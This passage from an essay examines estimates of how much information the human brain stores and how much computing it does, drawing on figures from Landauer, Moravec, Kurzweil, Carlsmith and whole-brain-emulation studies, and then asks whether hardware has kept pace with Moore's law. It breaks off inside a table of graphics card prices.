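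This figure is also exactly Turing's guess for the imitation game. The match may not be a coincidence, because a conversation draws mostly on what people can bring to mind. His comparison with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* also reappears in *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge*, which uses the encyclopaedia as a rough estimate of what an average person knows and notes that it fits on two CDs when compressed. The same paper estimates the brain's raw capacity from its neurons instead of its synapses and gets 1,000 to 10,000 megabytes, which is less than one bit per neuron.

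Landauer's method misses some kinds of learning. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle, or consider the size of working memory. More generally, a test can detect only the information that its questions cover. The method also leaves out whatever a person was born with, though an artificial mind would need some equivalent.

Merkle nevertheless suggested, based on the small number, that people could build a device with human skills and abilities using little more hardware than they had in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". Landauer, by contrast, speculated that people might retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. If so, a machine with room only for the facts would not retrieve them as flexibly or creatively. Landauer's 1988 follow-up, *An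 Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, has a title that reads like a warning against Merkle's inference.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used a similar approach for behaviour in general. They asked how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply if the text is random.

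Memory and puzzle competitions supply some of their other figures:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

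A Rubik's Cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so someone who knows which one they are looking at has taken in about 65 bits. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, or about 226 bits. The cube is useful because the player studies it before moving it, so slow fingers can't limit the studying stage.

The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's survey also includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The record holders in the table are not typical. The New York Times (2024) reports that the 168,000 volunteers in the Finnish study behind the typing figure averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

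The senses take in far more information than a person puts out. A single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 × 10⁹. The optic nerve carries 10⁸ bits a second or less, because the retina has already compressed the signal. Zheng and Meister take sensory input to be 10⁹ bits a second and output to be 10, and they say nobody has explained this 10⁸-fold difference.

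Cook repeats the estimate that someone who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would end up with less than 4 gigabytes. This is the same calculation as Hooke's for a century of ideas, with ten bits a second in place of one idea, and it gives about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The synapses could hold 15,000 times as much, which Cook takes to mean that the brain has room for massive redundancy.

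Critics mostly object to what Zheng and Meister treat as noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of the task. In typing, the choice of key counts, but slight differences in force don't, because they don't change the text. That seems reasonable for a typist, but for a pianist the force on each key is part of the performance. Zheng and Meister admit they would find it hard to define a rate for dancing.

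Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including these would give a much higher rate. He seems right about how much the nervous system does, but his objection matters less for memory, because people don't have to remember most of the corrections they make while walking. Learning to walk does leave some information in the brain, though, and neither Landauer nor Zheng and Meister measured how much.

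Zheng and Meister themselves reply to several other objections. People see very little beyond the centre of gaze, even though they feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail, and guests at a dinner party who close their eyes struggle to describe the room. Stories of photographic memory are weak evidence. The most striking scientific report describes one person who seemed to memorise a pattern of 10,000 dots in two minutes, at roughly 100 bits a second, but no supporting reports have followed.

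Zheng and Meister's answer on unconscious learning is less convincing. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes. Seeing only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens' brains learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, because the range of angles had shrunk from 180 degrees to 40.

The new range of angles may take only two bits to state, but recording the rewired cortex synapse by synapse would take far more. Someone who wants to copy the kitten's brain needs the wiring, unless they know a rule that produces it from the range of angles. It is also a large extrapolation from the angles of stripes to everything an animal learns without noticing, such as the sound of a particular voice.

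The brain's capacity would be full only if the critics were right by a very wide margin. To fill 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in a century, a person would have to retain about 150,000 new bits every second. Even at 1,000 bits a second, a hundred times Zheng and Meister's figure, the total would be under one per cent of capacity. But 150,000 bits a second is only about one part in 7,000 of what the senses take in, so the synapses could still fill up if the brain stores a small fraction of its raw input.

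### Counting everything

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the first modern computers, went further and assumed that the brain keeps all of its input. His estimate appeared in 1958, the year after he died:

- 14 impressions a second per nerve cell, at about 1 bit each × 10¹⁰ nerve cells = 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits a second
- 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits a second × 2 × 10⁹ seconds (about 60 years) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

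He thought there was some evidence that people never truly forget anything, and that old impressions just move out of the centre of attention. He also treated every nerve cell as if it were a sense receptor. Most nerve cells get their signals from other nerve cells, so his calculation counts the same information again each time one cell passes it to the next. Merkle thought the total was almost certainly too high. If 10¹⁴ synapses stored that total, each would have to hold 2.8 million bits.

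Von Neumann wrote that nobody knew where in the nervous system memory was, or even whether it had an organ of its own, and he never claimed that synapses held it. His estimate of the brain's capacity is best read as the storage the brain would need if it kept a record of its own activity.

The largest estimate counts the bits needed to describe the brain's molecules rather than its memories. Merkle calculated elsewhere that the whole brain takes 2 × 10²⁷ bits to describe, assuming 50 bits for each of its 4 × 10²⁵ molecules. The Bekenstein bound, a limit from physics on the information that any region of space can contain, is higher still. About nine tenths of those molecules are water, since a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and more than three quarters of that is water. Nearly all of the bits therefore describe the positions of water molecules, which would move long before anyone could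 record them. Drinking water changes which water molecules are in the brain and where they are, but the person stays the same, so most of those bits have nothing to do with who they are.

### Which of these is N?

| Source of the estimate | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10⁹ | What an adult has learned and can show in a test |
| Zheng and Meister's rate, for a century | 3 × 10¹⁰ | The most a person could take in and use, with no sleep or forgetting |
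| Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits × 10¹⁴ synapses | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | What the strengths of the synapses could hold |
| *the brain and the web* | 4 × 10¹⁵ | A list of every connection and its strength |
| Buttazzo | 4 × 10¹⁶ | Computer memory for 10¹⁵ synapses at 32 bits each, plus some extra |
| Von Neumann | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | Every signal that reaches every nerve cell in 60 years |
| Merkle's count of molecules | 2 × 10²⁷ | The physical state of the brain at one moment |

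Estimates of the same quantity differ much less than the table suggests. The lifetime total from Zheng and Meister's rate is about ten times what Landauer's 2 bits a second gives before accounting for forgetting. The whole difference comes from assuming five times the rate, 24 hours a day instead of 16, and 100 years instead of 70. Buttazzo's figure is 85 times the synaptic capacity based on Bartol and colleagues' measurement, because he assumed ten times as many synapses and nearly seven times as many bits for each, then added a quarter for other internal states. These are real disagreements that better measurements could settle, but they cover about two of the table's eighteen orders of magnitude.

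The rest of the spread comes from the choice of what to count, and this weakens the defence that the predicted date hardly depends on N. Buttazzo's trend line reaches Landauer's 10⁹ bits in 1998, the synaptic capacity in 2021 and the molecular description in 2072. Real computers have fallen well behind the line, so the actual dates would be later and further apart. A mistake about the number of bits in a synapse shifts the predicted date far less than a mistake about whether a mind needs the facts a person remembers, the synapses that hold them, or something finer than either.

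The figures for synapses and their connections are the most defensible starting point for a copy of a particular brain, though the total would be higher if neurons also store memories internally. Nobody has shown that any figure in the table is the minimum for a mind in general. Landauer's figure is too low if a mind needs spare capacity to use what it knows, and the synaptic figures may be much too high if most of the brain's capacity is redundant or empty.

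## How much computing does a brain do?

Buttazzo estimated how much a brain stores, but Moravec, Kurzweil and most later forecasters estimated how fast it works, in operations per second. A rate lets a forecaster compare part of the brain with a program that does the same job, without knowing what a synapse stores. Speed also came to look like the harder requirement. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) expected large computers to be able to store a model of every neuron in a human brain within the foreseeable future, but thought running the model as fast as a living brain would be a more serious problem.

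Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed from its memory capacity. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, because customers found machines with less memory for their speed too limited and machines with more too slow. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, so by the same ratio it should run at about 100 million MIPS. He got the same number from a different calculation, based on the eye.

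### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec started there because neuroscientists understand it better than most of the brain, and because programmers had already written robot vision software that does a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. The rest is multiplication:

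- 10⁶ patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the size of the brain divided by the size of the retina) = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Moravec sometimes used 75,000 instead of 100,000, which rounds to the same answer. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. In the late 1990s, the computing power $1,000 could buy was doubling every year, which is how he arrived at the 2020s.

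In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain have such different structures. He preferred to count neurons. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² of them and the retina has 10⁸, so the multiplier is only 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but the smaller multiplier gives 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions a second, so by his reasoning the estimate was too large. Moravec had used 10¹³ in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, when he scaled by neuron count.

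Moravec replied that two small neurons use about as much tissue and energy as one neuron of twice the size. Evolution should therefore favour as much computing as possible in each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. This is a good argument for comparing two parts of the brain that evolved under similar constraints, but the retina is unusual because it has to be thin and transparent. Moravec accepted that this might have made it either denser in computing than the rest of the brain or less dense, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

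His figure for the retina's volume is also doubtful. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about ten square centimetres. With that area and the same thickness, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 3 × 10¹² instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case their close match supported the estimate. But nobody has measured this efficiency, and if the estimate had been a billion MIPS, an efficiency of one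 three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Kasparov also considered far fewer positions than Deep Blue, so equal results at chess needn't mean equal amounts of computing.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer as much power for other tasks as Deep Blue had for chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998, and only the programming was missing. Moravec answered that ordinary processors often catch up with specialised hardware, as they had with modems.

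The starting figure of 1,000 MIPS has problems too. For the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed four methods of estimating the brain's computing power, including scaling up from one region, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in the light.

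Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that leave the retina. Carlsmith estimates that such a network would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The multiplier from retina to brain ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

| Starting point | Retina, operations per second | Whole brain, operations per second |
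|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

Estimates based on the same piece of tissue therefore differ by a factor of 100 million. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the predicted dates differ by 40 years. Carlsmith is very unsure about the higher figures, partly because nobody has shown that the networks need all the computing they use. However, the networks still don't reproduce everything the retina does.

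Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ operations to classify a picture, or about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guessed that a comparable task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity, and that a network would need a hundred times as much computing to do the task as well as a person. These guesses give his middle estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls the guesses "very made-up", and other values he considered reasonable give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

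Neither the retina nor the visual cortex is a good sample of the brain. The retina is more specialised than most of it and changes less with experience. The visual cortex is more typical, but it also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so nobody knows how much of its work an image classifier does.

### Counting signals at synapses

The alternative is to count what the brain's parts do. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He described a hundred trillion connections all working at once, so each would have to do 200 calculations a second. He expected that a thousand dollars would buy as much computing as the brain does in about twenty years.

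In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations a second for a machine that does what the brain does, and about 10¹⁹ for one that simulates it synapse by synapse. Copying a particular person would presumably require the second. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a lower figure, about 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his best-known date, 2045, seems to depend on a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. That is a different threshold from matching one brain, so changes in his brain estimates matter less to the date than one might expect.

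Dettmers (2015) argued that Kurzweil's estimate was many orders of magnitude too low. He estimated that knowledge of neuroscience doubles about every year, so that in 2005 Kurzweil could have had only about 0.1 per cent of what scientists knew ten years later. That would be a reason to distrust Kurzweil's estimate, but it doesn't show whether the true number is higher or lower. Dettmers's better evidence comes from specific discoveries, such as the finding that the brain's connections process information as well as carrying it between cells. If one neuron does the work of a small network, counting one operation per signal misses most of the computation.

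Kurzweil's 200 calculations per connection look high for a different reason, which is that most neurons are quiet most of the time. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. His main estimate starts from that rate:

- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second × 1 to 100 operations each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

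One operation is enough for a simple model, in which a signal just adds to the receiving cell's activity. The extra factor of 100 allows for complications. The total also leaves 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which is enough for several models that include processing in the neuron's branches.

Carlsmith leaves out most of what happens inside a cell because, he argues, it can affect behavior only by changing the signals the cell sends. He also assumes that learning, and chemical signals outside the synapses, won't add much to the total. These chemical signals are mostly slower and less precise than ordinary nerve signals, and a slow process needs fewer updates per second. Some of the experts disagreed, and he acknowledges that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

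The true figure could be above or below this range. Researchers trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each of them might be unnecessary. Counting parts can also overestimate computing power. For a man-made computer, the same method can give more FLOP/s than the machine can perform. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger.

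Moravec made a similar objection in 1998. Sandberg had offered him a second estimate, based on cortical columns, which are groups of about 100 neurons. It came to 10¹⁶ signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that is 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the final computation is what matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

### How much detail does a model need?

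Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second works out to about 1,000 a second for each neuron. He said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He was imagining very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, and a programmer would have to know what a group does to write one.

Sandberg and Bostrom considered a way to avoid needing that knowledge. In whole brain emulation, scientists would scan a particular brain and build a computer model that reproduces its internal workings. They would need to know how each small part behaves, but they could build the model without understanding how the parts add up to memory or language. The price is more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels of detail from the neuroscientist John Fiala and, for most of them, estimated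 what a model of a human brain would require:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and the signals between them | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
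| 7 | The above, plus proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | The above, plus where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The first two levels treat the brain as a set of large modules, and the last is quantum physics. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no speed for these three.

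Each speed estimate is the number of parts multiplied by the operations needed to update one part and the number of updates per second. A more detailed model has more parts, but the number of updates can matter even more. A level 4 model takes a thousand steps for each second of brain time, while a level 10 model takes 10¹⁵ because molecules move so quickly. The figures are rough, and the entries for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations, 1,000 steps) multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the listed total.

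The updates also explain much of the difference between level 4 and Carlsmith's lower range, although both estimates are based on the number of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's model updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. Carlsmith counts only the signals that arrive, at most one a second for the average synapse.

A model can leave out the finer details only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events at a larger scale don't depend on the particulars at a smaller one. Computers have scale separation, so a program that imitates an old computer has to reproduce its logic but not the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies affect large ones, and nobody can predict the flow exactly without following all of it. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation would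 be infeasible if the brain turned out to be like turbulent water at every scale.

The evidence on how detailed an emulation must be is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes have large effects. But the brain is noisy, and it works even though its molecules never do exactly the same thing twice. An emulation might therefore only have to be accurate to within that noise. It would drift away from what the original brain would have done, but no further than that brain could have drifted by chance. This argument makes level 10 look unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether level 4 is enough.

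At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom asked experts which level of detail a brain emulation would need. Merkle and Hanson were among the participants. Most thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two suspected that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing what makes one brain different from another would require at least level 4, and that a full account of how the brain computes would probably need level 6 or deeper.

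Level 6 requires ten million times as much computing speed as level 4. On Sandberg and Bostrom's trend for supercomputers, a million dollars buys enough computing for level 4 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2044. On their slower trend for ordinary computers, the years are 2042 and 2087. A later model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where they both worked, treats the required level as random, with an average around detailed electrophysiology and a variance of one level. This reflects the uncertainty better than choosing a single level, but the average still comes from the 2007 workshop.

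### Energy and communication

Carlsmith's two remaining methods avoid the question of detail. One uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit. (This is the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the psychologist who measured memory.) The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If an ordinary computer erases at least one bit for every arithmetic operation, it can't do more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the same power. With the circuits that current chips use to multiply numbers, the limit is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

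This would be a firm upper limit if brains computed the way chips do, but they may not. In theory, a machine can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Several experts told Carlsmith they were still confident that the number of bits the brain erases is far greater than the number of operations a computer would need to match it. He thinks they are probably right but doesn't consider the limit certain.

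The other method starts from how much information the brain moves. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* recommends it as a fairly independent check on the estimates by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a random network. If a signal crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain runs at 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Top supercomputers can perform about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, so one that could communicate as well as the brain would typically perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

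The conversion assumes that the brain divides its resources between communication and arithmetic as a supercomputer does. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single graphics processor and concluded that the processor communicates at least as well as the brain. His comparison suggests that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, at most a hundredth of the AI Impacts figure. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate.

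Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software, and he sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be enough, which may be much more than the minimum. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

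Carlsmith also declines to call any of his numbers the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. The number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge depends on what one wants to know. On his account, N depends on the machine and program meant to do the brain's work as well as on the brain, whereas the information-content argument treats N as a property of the brain, like its weight.

Carlsmith does not offer a date either. Somebody would still have to create the software, and training a program can take far more computing than running it. For example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Carlsmith also counts only arithmetic, and assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

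### Memory as the bottleneck

That last assumption is now harder to accept. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) revisited the question 17 years after Sandberg and Bostrom and found the hardware requirements still "radically uncertain", because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. But they think memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does.

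A simple model represents each neuron's voltage by a single number, which rises when signals arrive and otherwise decays. When the number reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the number resets. This takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time, so 10¹¹ neurons would need 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Simulating the synapses takes additional computation, often more than the neurons themselves. A more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments, models the flow of ions in each, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use.

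Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern graphics processor could run either model of a worm or fly brain, and that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster. A human brain would need a cluster on the scale of the largest that AI companies have built. One team has used 14,000 graphics processors for a highly simplified model about the size of a human brain.

Both estimates could be too low, because they leave out the brain's supporting cells and the chemicals that adjust the behaviour of groups of neurons. They also leave out lasting changes to synapses, so neither emulation could form new memories. That might be acceptable for studying how the brain responds from one second to the next, but the forecasters had in mind a machine that learns.

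Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS no longer holds. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and could do 41 trillion operations a second, or about four operations a second for each byte. The American supercomputer El Capitan is 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times the memory, so it can do more than 300 operations a second for each byte. El Capitan is fast enough for Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, which they estimated would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but its 5.4 petabytes of memory are less than the 8 petabytes they estimated the model would need.

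A programmer can sometimes make up for a lack of memory with extra computing. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step. This works for a made-up brain, whose wiring follows a rule the programmer chose, but not for a copy of a particular person's brain.

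Moving the data is also a problem. A large model has to be spread over thousands of chips, and a standard simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Much of the result then has to travel between chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by 1.4, so processors increasingly have to wait for data.

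Programmers could reduce the traffic by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, much as Carlsmith did in his count. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the computing by a few orders of magnitude, but by less when many neurons fire at once. This method also doesn't suit the more detailed neuron models, in which the voltage changes constantly, and most software for graphics processors doesn't yet support it.

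One proposal for finding out which details of a brain a model needs is to start with worms, young zebrafish and flies. Researchers would record the activity of an animal's brain, map its wiring and molecules, and test how much they can leave out of a model before it stops behaving like the animal. That would be better evidence than a poll of experts, although a detail that makes no difference in a fly might still matter in a human brain.

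## Has hardware kept to the predicted curve?

Computers have kept improving since Moravec, Buttazzo and Kurzweil made their forecasts, but more slowly than any of the three assumed, and memory has fallen much further behind than speed. The size of the gap depends on what one measures. At least five quantities go by the name of Moore's law:

- the number of transistors on a chip, which is what Moore himself wrote about
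- the speed of a processor
- the memory a dollar buys, which limits the PC memory that Buttazzo extrapolated
- the computation a dollar buys, which Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated
- the computation a joule of energy buys, which the physicist Lawrence Krauss used to argue that computers are about 120 years behind the brain

Progress in one measure of hardware doesn't guarantee progress in another. In 2004 Intel sold a processor with a clock speed of 3.8 billion cycles a second, and the fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 billion. Over the same period the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a hundredfold. Higher clock speeds produce too much heat, so designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

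### How regular was Moore's law?

Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that the law survived only because people kept restating it. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chips. In the 1980s other people changed the doubling time to 18 months, though Moore complained, "I never said 18 months." In the 1990s they applied the law to processing power and then to the price of computing. Each version is a separate claim, and evidence for one doesn't support the next.

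The early evidence was also weaker than it looked. Moore had predicted 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. That year he reported that the prediction had come roughly true, citing a memory device with 16,384 bits, but Tuomi points out that Moore's calculations treated the device as having 64,000 components. Bigger chips and finer details explained only a 640-fold increase since 1959. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit design.

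People who plot Moore's law also have some freedom in where they put the points. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but dating it by the number shipped would place it at about 1983. Either year is defensible, and a few choices like this can make an uneven history look like a straight line.

Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's processors and found that the number of transistors doubled every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, then every 54 months in the Pentium era. Over the full period, however, the count grew from 2,250 in Intel's first processor in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000. That is a doubling about every two years, as Moore said in 1975. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion transistors. A 28-year forecast depends on the long-run average, so it can still be accurate if growth is slow for a decade.

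But the transistor count kept up partly because Intel began putting memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, and memory packs transistors more densely. One Celeron processor went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months in 1998 because Intel added memory to it.

The information-content argument depends on prices, and Tuomi makes a mistake about them. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by estimating how much of a price change reflects better features. Tuomi converted their results into halving times and concluded that prices had never halved every 18 months. His halving times are too long. A price that falls by 41 per cent a year halves in 16 months, not the 24 months that a quantity growing by 41 per cent a year takes to double.

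| Quality-adjusted prices | Fall per year | Halving time in Tuomi's paper | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| PCs, 1995–2000, by another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

By one method, prices in the late 1990s fell slightly faster than the popular version of Moore's law requires, but by the other, over almost the same years, they fell at well under half that rate. Buttazzo's forecast needed about 23 doublings, which would take 31 years at the faster rate and 86 at the slower one. Even in hindsight, economists couldn't measure the growth rate precisely enough to tell whether the forecast date belongs in the first or second half of the century.

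### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil gets around the irregularities in Intel's chips with the argument that Buttazzo borrowed, that integrated circuits only continue a much older trend in computation per dollar. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he starts the trend with the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 American census, then goes through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. He sees no sign that the Depression or either world war affected the curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace them.

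The best support for his view is how often experts have predicted the end of chip progress too early. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers warned that heat, stray atoms and interference between wires would soon stop progress. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres. Chip makers have since gone far below that, but with improved versions of the ordinary transistor rather than the quantum devices that Moravec thought might take over. The molecular circuits that Kurzweil expected haven't replaced silicon either, although manufacturers now stack memory chips.

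Critics reply that physical resources are finite, so a curve that looks exponential will eventually flatten into an S. Kurzweil can accept this for each technology, since he expects a new S-curve to begin as the old one levels off. But he is generalising from four past transitions between technologies, and the physics that limits all computers could still stop a sixth technology from continuing the trend.

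*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives the energy use of Nvidia's Titan X graphics card as 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation. This is about 20 million times the minimum for the multiplication circuits in today's chips, based on Landauer's principle. Efficiency could therefore double 24 more times before reaching that limit, so the limit is no objection to a forecast that needs ten doublings.

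Costs may stop the growth sooner. Tuomi writes that exponential growth in the real world "usually ends when it starts to matter". By 2002 a new chip factory cost $2 billion. The industry had already been through several slumps, and each time a new use for chips had rescued it, first calculators, then personal computers, then the web. AI has since become another such use, but a new market may not appear every time the industry needs one.

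Kurzweil and Moravec both relied on computing power growing faster than its historical average. Kurzweil says that computation per dollar grew a trillionfold in 110 years, which is 40 doublings, or one every two and three-quarter years on average. His forecasts assume that the doubling time is now less than one year. Moravec also thought growth was accelerating. He put the doubling time at two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and suspected that it would shrink further. If growth returned to its average for the century, both men's dates would be too early.

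### What $1,000 buys

Hardware prices at first stayed fairly close to Moravec's curve. Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, read off his graph that $1,000 should buy about 2.3 million MIPS in 2015, or roughly $1 for each billion FLOP/s. She estimated the actual price at $3, which is close for a forecast made 18 years earlier. His graph showed a further 43-fold improvement over the next five years, reaching the level of a human brain in about 2020.

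Graphics cards give a rough idea of what happened next. They are the cheapest source of large amounts of arithmetic, and Nvidia has sold one for $999 at several points in the past decade:

| Card | Launch | Price | FLOP/s (32-bit numbers) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan X | March 2015 | $999 | 6.2 × 10¹² | 250 watts |
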